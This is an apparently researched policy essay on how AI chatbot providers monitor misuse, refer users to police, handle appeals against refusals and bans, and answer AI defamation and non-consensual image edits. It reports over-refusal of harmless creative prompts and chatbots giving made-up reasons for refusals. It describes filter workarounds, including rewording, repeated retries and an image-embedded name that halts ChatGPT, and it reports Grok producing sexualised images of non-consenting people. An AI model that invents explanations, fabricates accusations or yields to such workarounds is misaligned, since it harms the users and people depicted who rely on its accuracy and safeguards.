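The detector worked, and the chats reached human reviewers. If there was a failure, it was in the decision not to report the user. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* explains that, under the rule OpenAI described in 2025, a reviewer could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others. Violent scenes with no stated target or date don't clearly meet that test. It is also easy to judge the decision too harshly in hindsight. If one in 200 such accounts belonged to a future attacker, reporting all of them would send the police to 199 other people for every attacker they found. Many people would still want the police to have all 200 names, but the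 right choice depends on whether officers would make a phone call or break down a door.

The ban is harder to defend as a complete response. OpenAI was worried about the user, but banning them meant giving up its best chance of noticing whether the chats got worse. When reviewers disagree about a referral, a provider could instead restrict what the model will discuss, keep monitoring the account and set a date to review it.

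Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the decision "very disturbing" and summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa on 24 February, according to Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter’s Plans?*. By late April, OpenAI was describing its rule differently. It still reports an "imminent and credible" risk to others, but it now calls the criteria flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, the means or the timing. Futurism noticed that OpenAI's post does not mention Tumbler Ridge, so the connection is an inference, but the new wording addresses the kind of case that the old wording handled badly. The dispute inside the company continued. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that employees were alarmed by failures to report violence, according to AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures* (2026).

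### The Florida arrest

On 26 September 2026, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she intended to "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. Early the next morning, she allegedly wrote about getting a new gun and a "last chance". According to an arrest report, Anthropic's software flagged the messages, which were sent to human reviewers because of their severity, and the reviewers told the police. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), which describes the arrest report, notes that Anthropic has not confirmed how it handled the case.

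News of the arrest was out by 5 October, so the sequence took nine days at most. Anthropic normally gives user data to governments only in response to a valid legal demand. It makes an exception when it believes someone faces imminent death or physical harm and quick disclosure may help prevent it. A specific target, a gun and a "last chance" make a much stronger case for that exception than the Tumbler Ridge chats did, at least as the press has described those chats.

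The woman is charged with making a written threat, a second-degree felony, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). The sheriff said she had used Claude like a "diary". Florida's law covers threats sent or posted in a way that lets someone else view them, so a court may have to decide whether typing to a chatbot counts, since the company's staff can read it.

A provider can call the police about a possible shooting before settling that question, but it needs to tell users plainly that people may read their chats. A user who writes a threat despite knowing this can't reasonably feel tricked when the provider acts on it.

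### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, which it says are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, lists details the company left out, including the countries involved, the number of arrests, the total for any earlier quarter and the number of users or conversations behind the figure. OpenAI has promised a safety report for early 2027 but has not said that it will contain these details.

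Referrals are rare. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, and 200 referrals would be about one for every 800,000 of them. The real rate must be lower, because ChatGPT has other users too. This doesn't tell us whether OpenAI reports too few people or too many. A company that made 200 referrals might have found nearly all the dangerous users it could identify, or it might have missed hundreds and reported dozens of harmless people, such as novelists.

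OpenAI reports separately on cases in which the authorities contact the company. Its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* counts ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025, and the company disclosed data in response to only one. There were 28 such requests in the first half of 2026. OpenAI now seems to contact the police far more often than it receives emergency requests from them.

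To support its claim about violent plots, OpenAI linked to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Police accused the farmer of using ChatGPT for two months to talk about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. That puts his arrest around 20 June, before the third quarter began, so his case is probably not among the 200.

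The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not see whether ChatGPT had proposed a story, asked leading questions or urged him to get help. A referral should include both sides of the exchange and enough earlier chat to show how the subject came up. This reveals more about the user, but an excerpt can make an innocent person look guilty.

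### Finding patterns without reading every chat

Monitoring finds only the problems that someone has decided to look for. In 2025, when some ChatGPT users were losing touch with reality, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. So the company did not see how common the disturbing conversations had become, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Nobody would have built a classifier for delusions before knowing that they were a problem.

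In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system it built to find patterns in conversations that nobody had thought to search for. A model first writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Another program converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and Clio uses these to group similar summaries. A model gives each group a title and a description, such as "help with debugging web apps", and arranges the groups under broader headings. Clio drops groups that contain too few conversations or users, because a description of a very small group could identify someone. Staff can then browse the descriptions without opening the conversations.

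When Anthropic ran Clio on a million Claude conversations, the largest categories were everyday uses such as coding, education and business. Anthropic also found a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce search engine spam. A reviewer who read only one of those chats might have seen nothing wrong. Anthropic also used Clio to check its other detectors, some of which had flagged harmless conversations, such as fantasy game players discussing how to defeat monsters.

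In 2025, Anthropic's researchers applied a similar idea to models that operate a computer. Their system summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries. This can expose an operation like a click farm, where each click looks harmless on its own.

The same step that protects privacy makes Clio a poor way to find a lone attacker. If only one user is planning to attack a particular school, Clio either puts the conversation in a large group about school or violence, or drops it because its group is below the minimum size. Clustering is better suited to problems that involve many users, such as a new scam or a change to a model that makes it encourage delusions. Once staff know about the problem, they can train a classifier to find individual cases, or fix the model so that there are fewer cases to find.

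Clio does not remove the privacy problem either, since a model still processes every chat. Anthropic has also run a version for safety investigations that lets authorised staff trace a group of chats back to particular accounts. Users' privacy therefore depends on which version the company runs and who may use it.

### Surveillance and the duty to warn

People tell chatbots things that they tell nobody else. A former OpenAI reviewer in the Pulitzer Center's story felt as if the job was reading people's diaries. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve the models as well as for safety. A user who accepts one kind of reading may well object to the other, so a provider should ask about each separately.

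Critics of monitoring worry most about people whose conversations are never reviewed but who hold back because they might be. A man who has frightening thoughts about hurting his family, but no wish to act on them, may not mention them after reading about the Florida arrest. A teenager may stop asking about suicide. There is some evidence that people behave this way. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found in 2016 that visits to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles dropped after US government surveillance was revealed in June 2013. People asking a chatbot for comfort could react less strongly than people looking up terrorism, or more strongly because they have more to hide.

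If monitoring makes people stop asking, it may reduce safety. They lose the crisis line and the careful answer that a milder system would have given them. Those with serious plans can switch to an open model on their own computer, where nobody monitors them. A provider that reports users will then mostly catch people who are careless or who half want someone to notice. Some of those people are dangerous, so there is still a case for reporting some users.

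Supporters of referral often compare a chatbot company to a therapist. In 1969, a student told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her about two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that if a therapist determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious threat to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

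A company that does nothing after a trained person has read a conversation and believed the threat is in much the same position as the therapist. The comparison is weaker while the company is still searching for dangerous conversations. A therapist has met the patient, can ask another question and treats perhaps a few dozen people, whereas a chatbot provider sees text from millions of strangers and can't easily tell a confession from a short story. These differences matter much less after the review, when the chance that the conversation is dangerous has risen, in the invented example, from one in 100,000 to 95%.

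The phrase "should have determined" is difficult because it extends liability to companies that should have known about a threat but didn't. That gives every provider a reason to read as much as it can and report anything doubtful. But if the law punishes only companies that knew about a threat, a company can protect itself by not looking. For chatbots, it seems better to punish a failure to refer a threat only when the company knew about it, and to separately require a reasonable detection system. A regulator could then ask whether the system was adequate without treating each missed conversation as an offence.

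### What the law requires

The American law that requires providers to report child abuse material they find does not require them to search for it.

When a user threatens violence, US federal law generally allows but does not require the provider to disclose the user's communications if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury makes disclosure necessary. AI Law Wiki says that chatbot companies, unlike social platforms, lack a clear legal duty to report planned violence, but this contrast is doubtful. Section 230, one of the laws the wiki cites, mainly protects platforms from liability for what their users post and does not require them to report threats. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, addresses suicide by requiring a procedure that refers the user to crisis services rather than to the police.

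The EU does set a threshold in Article 18 of the Digital Services Act. A hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is under way or is likely to happen. Whether a private chat counts as hosting is unsettled, but the case that it does is stronger here than it was for appeals, because the threat is usually in the user's own message, which the provider stores.

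"Suspicion" is a lower standard than OpenAI's "imminent and credible" standard, since a planned attack can be likely without being imminent. If a dozen employees argued about whether to call the police, as OpenAI's did in June 2025, that would be fairly good evidence that their company had become suspicious. Under Article 18, the company would still have to decide whether an attack was likely.

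## Give users a way to contest refusals and bans

Refusals, filters and monitoring are all sometimes wrong, and in a private chat the user is often the only person who can point out a mistake. The user may want to contest a refusal, the blocking or hiding of an answer by a filter, or a restriction on their account. How much a successful complaint can fix depends on what still exists when someone reviews the decision.

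### What a reviewer can restore

A platform that restores a post puts back exactly what it took down. A chatbot provider can do much the same with a suspended account if it has kept the chat history and settings.

When a filter stops an answer partway through, the model has already written some of it. If the provider logged that text, a reviewer can read what the filter flagged and release it. The model still has to write the rest, which may differ from what it would have written without the interruption.

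When a user appeals a refusal, the reviewer has only the prompt to judge. The model wrote no answer to check for harm, and running the prompt again produces just one of many possible answers. The reviewer therefore has to decide whether the model should answer people who ask this kind of question, which is closer to changing a rule than to restoring a deleted post.

Changing the rule can still help everyone who asks afterwards. Suppose a filter wrongly refuses 500 people a week and the provider corrects it a week after the first complaint. The first 500 people gain nothing, but about 25,500 others get an answer over the rest of the year.

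### What 14 products offered in 2024

Few products had a procedure for contesting refusals and bans when Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied them for *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*. They collected the policies of 14 web-based text and image generators run by US companies, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. They gathered most of the policies in September 2024, and those of Meta AI and xAI that December. The moderation rules were scattered over 44 web pages.

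Only five of the 14 clearly described an appeal short of legal action, and most of those appeals covered only account restrictions. Three invited feedback from users who thought a block was wrong. DreamStudio, an image generator that blurred pictures it classed as inappropriate, told unhappy users they could "always try again with a different prompt". Twelve of the 14 held users responsible for the model's output as well as their own prompts.

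To see how moderation worked in practice, Gao and colleagues searched seven Reddit forums in October 2024 for words such as "censor", "filter" and "appeal". They kept 1,123 threads (33,465 comments) about using six of the products for creative work such as fiction and pictures, then analysed a random sample of 130 threads (3,839 comments).

Users of all six products gave examples of filters stopping plainly malicious requests, such as pornography or scams, and some welcomed this. But users of five products also described blocks on harmless prompts. One person could not use the word "headshot" to ask for a portrait. Another got a picture of the superheroes Nightwing and Starfire getting married, but not one of Batman and Catwoman. Users of all six products thought the filters ignored context, for example by flagging violence in a medieval story.

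Complaining often made little difference. Users of five products said they received vague or useless explanations. Some asked the chatbot why it had blocked them, and it made up a reason or said it didn't know. Users of three products complained about the appeals themselves. One user waited five months to get an OpenAI account back. A Midjourney user who appealed received an automatic reply that "our AI moderator" thought the prompt probably broke the rules.

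People who post about moderation on Reddit are more likely than others to have had trouble with it, so we can't use the study to estimate how often these problems happen. The products have also changed since 2024, but the study still shows how a complaint can fail.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic let users contest now

The two companies' current rules still give users much better ways to contest account penalties than refusals. OpenAI lets users ask for a review of a warning, a temporary suspension or a permanent closure, normally through a link in the email that announces it. OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026) lists enforcement actions that users can appeal, such as limiting accounts, blocking shared content and removing forum posts, but the list does not include refusing to answer a question.

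People who build a custom version of ChatGPT, called a GPT, have a better remedy. If OpenAI stops distributing a GPT, its builder can edit it or appeal within the product. A published GPT is hosted content, so the builder can correct it and OpenAI can restore it.

Anthropic has an appeal form for banned users, a "Request a review" button for members of a paused organisation, and an email address for disputing warnings. It says replies are slower than usual. Banned users can still log in and export their data, though Anthropic may restrict what they can take. Allowing exports is an easy way to limit the damage from a mistaken ban.

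EU law does not guarantee users a way to contest every refusal or ban. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that users can challenge "certain" moderation decisions through the complaint system in Article 20 of the Act. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the Act.

### How often Anthropic reverses a ban

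Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The earlier figures in the table come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the 2025 and January 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
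|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The share of successful appeals roughly tripled in 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them, or different kinds of people may have appealed. Outsiders can't tell, and they can't check whether the other 356,000 appeals should have succeeded. Some of those may still have been waiting for a decision.

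Anthropic reversed about 0.4% of its bans, but that figure doesn't measure how many bans were mistaken. The company bans accounts that misuse Claude and accounts created in countries it doesn't serve, and it does not give separate totals. If most of the 11.4 million banned accounts were throwaways whose owners never appeal, the rate of mistaken bans among real customers could be much higher. OpenAI's EU figures are not a good comparison because OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions.

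A mistaken ban can affect many people at once. In April 2026, Anthropic cut off Belo, a company whose 60 employees used Claude in their daily work. Anthropic's email cited a breach of its usage policy but gave no details, and the only way to respond was an online form. Belo's chief executive complained on X, and Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, apparently because the ban had been a false positive. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) could not establish whether the publicity led to the reversal. Other users claimed they had been filling in the same form for months.

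A provider could avoid much of this harm by restricting only the account that triggered the alert and giving the organisation's administrator a day to respond, unless the danger is urgent. It should also tell the user enough to answer the accusation. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a recruiter claims to have lost a ChatGPT account after pasting in the CVs of security specialists. By the recruiter's account, which is the only one we have, OpenAI rejected the appeal with a standard message and would not consider another. A reply that named the rule and the offending messages would have shown whether OpenAI had understood the recruiter's explanation.

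### Trying again

Someone whose request is refused can usually rephrase it in seconds, and this often works because models' decisions depend heavily on wording. Another model can also answer the refused request, and even a weaker answer is often much better for an honest user than none. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic advised developers to send blocked requests automatically to an older model with different safeguards. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic built a similar step into the product, so that a less capable model answers requests on some risky topics. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and some of the requests were harmless.

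But retrying favours people with time and persistence. Suppose a filter stops 90% of attempts at a dangerous request, and each new wording has an independent chance of getting through. One attempt succeeds 10% of the time, while ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

An abuser can automate thousands of attempts to get past a refusal, while someone with an urgent question may give up after two. The chances of refusal are rarely independent from one attempt to the next, and some harmless questions are refused however the user words them.

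Honest users can also get into trouble for retrying. All 14 products that Gao and colleagues studied had rules against getting around their restrictions, and OpenAI lists attempts to bypass its filters as a reason for a warning. A novelist who rewords a blocked scene five times may look much like an attacker. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum for the coding tool Cursor, a developer quotes an error message that ends "Try a less sensitive prompt". A provider that gives this advice shouldn't count the user's next attempt as a violation.

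Even when a retry works, it doesn't correct the filter. The next person who uses the original wording gets the same refusal.

### Feedback and reasons

A feedback button lets the provider count how often users object to refusals and see which subjects draw the most objections, but the user gets no decision. In *Moderation cannot be appealed, is this an OpenAI trick?*, another forum thread, someone suggested emailing OpenAI's support team a bug report headed "over-refusal". Treating a wrong refusal as a bug is reasonable because the correction has to be made in the software, but a company can close a bug report without telling the user whether the refusal was right.

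Giving users a reason helps more, provided the reason is true. Gao and colleagues recommend telling users at which stage the system blocked their request and which rule it may have broken. The component that made the decision should supply this information, because the chatbot's own explanation would be a guess. They also recommend publishing any list of banned words. That would help honest users, but abusers would also learn exactly which words to avoid. Naming the rule, such as "possible overdose", reveals much less and still lets the user explain why it doesn't apply.

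### Access approved in advance

Professionals who often run into refusals can instead prove who they are beforehand. Anthropic offers Mythos only to vetted security professionals and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Mythos is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is generally available with stricter safeguards. The "Red" tier of OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved organisations fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra for work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses).

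Verification lowers *p*, the probability of harm in the earlier formula. Suppose 2% of all people who ask for a working exploit would misuse it, but only 0.1% of verified professionals would. If the refusal threshold is 1%, the provider should refuse the general public and help the verified professionals. A single decision to verify someone can then prevent hundreds of mistaken refusals.

Anthropic asks individuals applying to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) for a physical photo ID, a description of their work, and sometimes a live selfie. It aims to decide within two days for the lowest of the three tiers, which covers defensive work. The middle tier covers authorised attacks and is open only to organisations. Anthropic aims to decide on those applications within two weeks, but reviews are running late. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

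Some people with legitimate work will still be left out. The programme excludes free accounts and normally requires Anthropic to retain users' data. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's rules, from October, the company could also reject an organisation because of its legal environment or because it mainly serves military or police customers. The developer in the Cursor thread couldn't find a way to apply through Cursor. OpenAI acknowledged to Axios that its limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate defensive work. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company wants very few users to need special access, which will require filters that make fewer mistakes about users without it.

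Verified users get blocked too. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email a customer posted online, invites approved users to report suspected false positives on a form and promises that staff will "review the specific block". This process is closer to an appeal against a single refusal than anything in the two companies' general appeal rules, but the email sets no deadline and doesn't promise a decision. An earlier version of the programme's instructions, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, also offered a "report or appeal form". The current instructions tell blocked users to check their settings and tier, and don't mention a form.

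### A minimum procedure for one refused question

None of this helps a nurse who needs an answer during a night shift. Suppose the nurse asks a general chatbot how to combine morphine with a sedative for a patient who already takes morphine every day, and what dose might stop the patient's breathing. A filter flags the question as a sign of a possible overdose, and the chatbot refuses.

The refusal should name the rule it applied and include a button for contesting the decision, with space for a short explanation. It should also advise the nurse to call the on-call pharmacist or doctor, so that the patient's care doesn't wait for a review. The table sets out a minimum procedure. Its deadlines are proposals, not any company's current practice.

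| Deadline | What the provider does | What the nurse receives |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Saves the refusal | The rule, a case number and advice on whom to call |
| 15 seconds | Has a stronger model reassess the question | A full answer, a partial answer or a second refusal |
| One working day | Has a clinician review the case if the nurse still objects | A decision with reasons, and an answer if the refusal was wrong |
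| One week | Corrects the filter and tests the correction | A note of what changed |

The saved record should contain the question, the nurse's explanation, any earlier messages needed to understand them, and whatever the model had already written. It should also list the model version, the component that triggered the refusal, the rule it applied, and its score and threshold. The form should include a notice to the nurse that a person may read the exchange, and a request to leave out anything that identifies the patient.

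The stronger model can't verify that the person is a nurse. Someone planning an overdose could type the same explanation, so the model has to judge what would happen if everyone who wrote this received the answer. It may be best to give a partial answer that explains how the drugs interact, what to monitor and when to get urgent help, without giving a fatal dose. If a hospital had verified its staff in advance, the chatbot could safely give more detail.

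The human reviewer should be a pharmacist, nurse or doctor, because a general moderator may not know that the question is routine. This need not take many people. Suppose a service gives 10 million answers a day and refuses 1% of requests, about 100,000. If users contest 3.5% of those refusals, about the rate at which Anthropic's banned users appeal, there are 3,500 cases a day. If the stronger model settles 80% of them, 700 remain. Seven people could review 100 each, and only some of them would need medical training.

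If the reviewer finds that the refusal was wrong, the decision should also apply to the next nurse who asks a similar question. The provider can allow near-identical questions immediately, then use the case to correct the filter for a wider range of questions. Engineers might write 50 variations, with other drugs, other wordings and some messages from people who seem to be in crisis. They should release the correction only if the filter allows the clinical questions and still catches the dangerous ones. This test makes it harder for abusers to weaken the filter by contesting correct refusals.

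Some people will flood the system with baseless complaints, and OpenAI already warns that it may act against users who misuse its complaints process. A daily limit on contested refusals would control most of this. Losing a contest shouldn't count against the user's account, because a nurse who fears a ban will probably not contest a refusal.

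## Protect people harmed by outputs they never see

A button for contesting a refusal helps the person who typed the question, but not the person the answer is about. If a chatbot tells an employer that a job applicant has a fraud conviction, the applicant may never hear back.

People usually discover such statements by luck. In late 2024 Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. According to its complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers had searched on Google and read that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. There was no such lawsuit. Wolf River found out because some customers explained why they had left, but people who read the claim and never called the company had no reason to mention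 it.

Sexual images of real people raise the same problem but need a different remedy. A provider often depends on someone to report a false accusation, because a filter can't determine from the words "she stole from her employer" whether the claim is true. But the provider knows without a complaint that its model shouldn't undress a stranger in a photo.

### Notice-and-blocking

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argues in *Large Libel Models* (2023) that AI companies can be liable for what their models write about people. He proposed a remedy for false statements called notice-and-blocking, in which the provider responds to a complaint by stopping its model from producing the statement again. A draft of the article, posted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy as *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, sketches how blocking could work.

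A man the draft calls R.R. tells the company that its model reported a federal prosecution that never happened and supported it with invented newspaper quotes. An employee searches the newspapers and court records and finds nothing. The company then adds the accusation to a table of statements the model should not make. Each time the model writes an answer, a filter compares it with the table and removes any match. Adding an entry doesn't require retraining the model.

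The model may word the accusation differently each time, so the filter will miss some versions and block some harmless mentions of R.R., but Volokh asks only for reasonable steps. Users can often trick a filter, but this matters less here than with weapons instructions because most people who look up R.R. want the truth, and someone who manipulates the model into repeating the accusation has good reason to doubt it. Volokh also would not expect the company to investigate when the accused person disputes an allegation that its model accurately reported from a credible source.

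American libel law gives the company a reason to act on a complaint. A public figure who sues must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. A company can't know when it designs a model what the model will invent about R.R., but it can know after R.R. sends the evidence. The draft compares the company to a bookseller, who can become liable for a libellous book after learning what it contains. Private individuals can often win more easily, by proving negligence and actual harm.

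Blocking an accusation can keep it from reaching new readers, but it doesn't correct what earlier readers were told. Suppose that 1,000 people a month ask about R.R. and 2% of the answers contain the accusation. If R.R. finds out after six months, 120 people have already read it. A filter that catches 90% of the repetitions cuts the number of new readers from 20 a month to two, but the first 120 still have no reason to doubt what they read. Volokh (2021) observed in *The Duty Not to Continue Distributing Your Own Libels* that libel law developed when newspapers left the publisher's control as soon as they were printed. A private answer is more like one of those newspapers than like a web page, because it can't be taken down.

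Unlike a newspaper, a provider that keeps logs could search for the accusation and show a correction to every account that received it, without telling R.R. who those people were. This would mean searching private chats, and it would remind some people of a rumour they had forgotten, so R.R. should decide whether the corrections go out.

### Blocking a whole name

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It stopped partway through the answer and displayed an error. Users soon found other names with the same effect, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had falsely said that Hood went to prison in a bribery scandal, when he was the person who had exposed it. It had also invented a sexual harassment accusation against Turley, who learned of it because Volokh came across it and told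 him.

OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and the company restored the name. Complaints like Hood's probably explain some of the other blocks.

The name alone triggered these blocks. In the example of R.R., a name block would stop all 20 false answers a month, along with the 980 harmless ones. The block on Hood's name stopped the true account of his whistleblowing as well as the false one. A name block also affects everyone else with the same name. David Faber was one of the blocked names, so a teacher with a pupil of that name could have had trouble getting help with a class list.

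A name block also lets strangers interfere with the product. Riley Goodside, who tests how language models respond to unusual prompts, put "David Mayer" in faint lettering in an image, and ChatGPT stopped when it read it. A website could use the same trick to prevent ChatGPT from summarising its pages.

A name block is defensible for a few days while engineers build something more precise. After that, the provider could run a second model whenever the name appears to check whether the answer states or implies the accusation. Very few answers mention any one complainant, so this would take little extra computing.

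### What the courts have decided

The best-known American case began in 2023, when a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, ChatGPT replied that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from the foundation. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. He sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* explains that the court thought no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the answer as fact.

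As *Walters v. OpenAI* shows, the people most likely to check an accusation, and so to warn the person it concerns, are also the least likely to believe it. Those who do believe it may never tell that person about it.

Later plaintiffs have tried to show that the company knew about the problem. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over 22 statements that its AI tools made between August and October 2025, including that he had assaulted women and shot a man in the leg. He had already sent two letters to Google's legal department. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). In *Walters*, nothing showed that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false, whereas Starbuck claims to have warned Google. When he sued, the Volokh Conspiracy (2025) suggested that continued output after a warning might establish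 actual malice.

Google objected that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements. Starbuck pointed to two people who had asked him about such claims, and to a response from Google's own AI that it had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. A chatbot's account of its own traffic is very weak evidence, but Adams accepted it for now because, at this stage in Delaware, a plaintiff only has to describe something that could be true. Proving it later may be hard, and any logs Google has would be much better evidence than the chatbot's number.

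The 22 statements also show a weakness in notice-and-blocking. They range from accusations by a fictitious ex-wife to a claim that Starbuck took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and a filter for any one of them would have missed most of the others. When a model keeps falsely accusing the same person of new crimes, the provider should block the whole category, for example by withholding any criminal accusation against that person unless software has opened a source and confirmed that it supports the accusation. Asking the model for sources would not be enough, since Starbuck alleges that Google's AI made up sources too.

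The other recent cases mostly concern AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays above its search results. The summaries resemble private outputs because Google generates them in response to a search, although many people may search for the same name.

- **Keene v. Google.** James Keene, whose story inspired the television series "Black Bird", alleges that Google apologised privately in 2025 for saying that he was serving a life sentence. An Overview allegedly repeated the claim in June 2026. A federal judge let part of the case proceed in September, and Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). He also objects to "drug-dealing kingpin", which is harder for an employee to check than a prison sentence.
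- **The Munich case.** Two publishing companies complained that an Overview tied them to fraud. A search after their formal warning gave much the same answer, as PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* recounts. On 28 May 2026 the court held Google directly liable and ordered it to stop. PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* puts the maximum fine at €250,000 for each breach. Google said it would appeal.
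- **Wolf River Electric v. Google.** The solar company sued in a Minnesota state court in March 2025. Google had the case moved to a federal court, and in July 2025 Wolf River asked for it to go back. Haynes Boone described that request as still pending.

The Munich court rejected Google's argument that users know not to trust AI answers blindly and can check the links, as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle. The Georgia court gave more weight to warnings against blindly trusting AI answers. A provider that operates in both countries can't rely on a disclaimer. The German order gives it a strong reason to block close variations of a statement as well as the exact words.

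### Complaints under data-protection law

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people ask for corrections. People can complain under the GDPR even if they have seen an error about themselves only on their own screen, whereas to win a defamation case they would have to show that somebody else received the statement.

In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could hide it only by blocking everything about the person. This is the name-block problem again, and blocking everything about a person is clearly worse than getting their birthday wrong.

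The group's second complaint, in March 2025, was much more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, but gave his real home town and the correct number of children. After ChatGPT gained web search, it stopped repeating the claim, but noyb argued that the false information might remain inside the model.

If a model no longer produces a statement, removing every trace of it from the model's weights would do little for the person it concerns. A regulator could still reasonably ask the provider to prove that the statement is gone by testing many versions of the question, with web search on and off. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so it would not have helped Wolf River.

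### Grok and the undressed photos

In August 2025 xAI gave Grok's image and video generator a "spicy" mode, which soon produced a topless video of Taylor Swift for a reporter at The Verge who hadn't asked for nudity. A much larger scandal began in late December, when X made it easy to edit other people's photos with Grok. Users replied to women's photos with requests to put the women in bikinis or transparent clothing, and Grok posted the results publicly under the originals.

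The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 of these images. It estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not look at the prompts, so some of the adults may have consented. The estimate leaves out Grok's separate app and website, where users could make pictures that never appeared on X. Journalists at Wired saw some of that material, which was more explicit, only because users had created links to share it.

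On 9 January 2026, X restricted Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers, but others could still use them in the separate app. Five days later, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that it would block users from generating such images where they were illegal.

Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photos of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 later that month, even though its public account had largely stopped posting them. The restrictions had reduced the sexualised images outsiders could see much more than those users could make in private.

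The table compares the measures that a company can take in a case like this.

| Measure | Effect on an image already posted | Effect on the next request |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the post | Ends its display there, but saved copies remain | None |
| Ban the user who asked | None | Stops that account |
| Restrict the tool to subscribers | None | Leaves fewer users, who are easier to identify |
| Block requests from some countries | None | Stops local users who don't disguise their location |
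| Refuse sexualised edits of real people | None | Stops every request that the filter recognises |

Just Security criticises the country-by-country block because the harm depends on who is in the picture, not where the user is. A user abroad can still make a fake image of a British woman, and it can reach people in Britain within minutes.

A worldwide refusal is therefore the only measure in the table that protects people who don't know they need protection. It would sometimes frustrate an adult who wants a revealing edit of their own photo, since the provider can't easily verify consent. That loss is small compared with the harm to someone who never agreed, so the provider should refuse even when it is far from certain the request is abusive. Face-based notice-and-blocking would be worse because the provider would have to store a faceprint of everyone who asked for protection, and everyone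 else would remain exposed.

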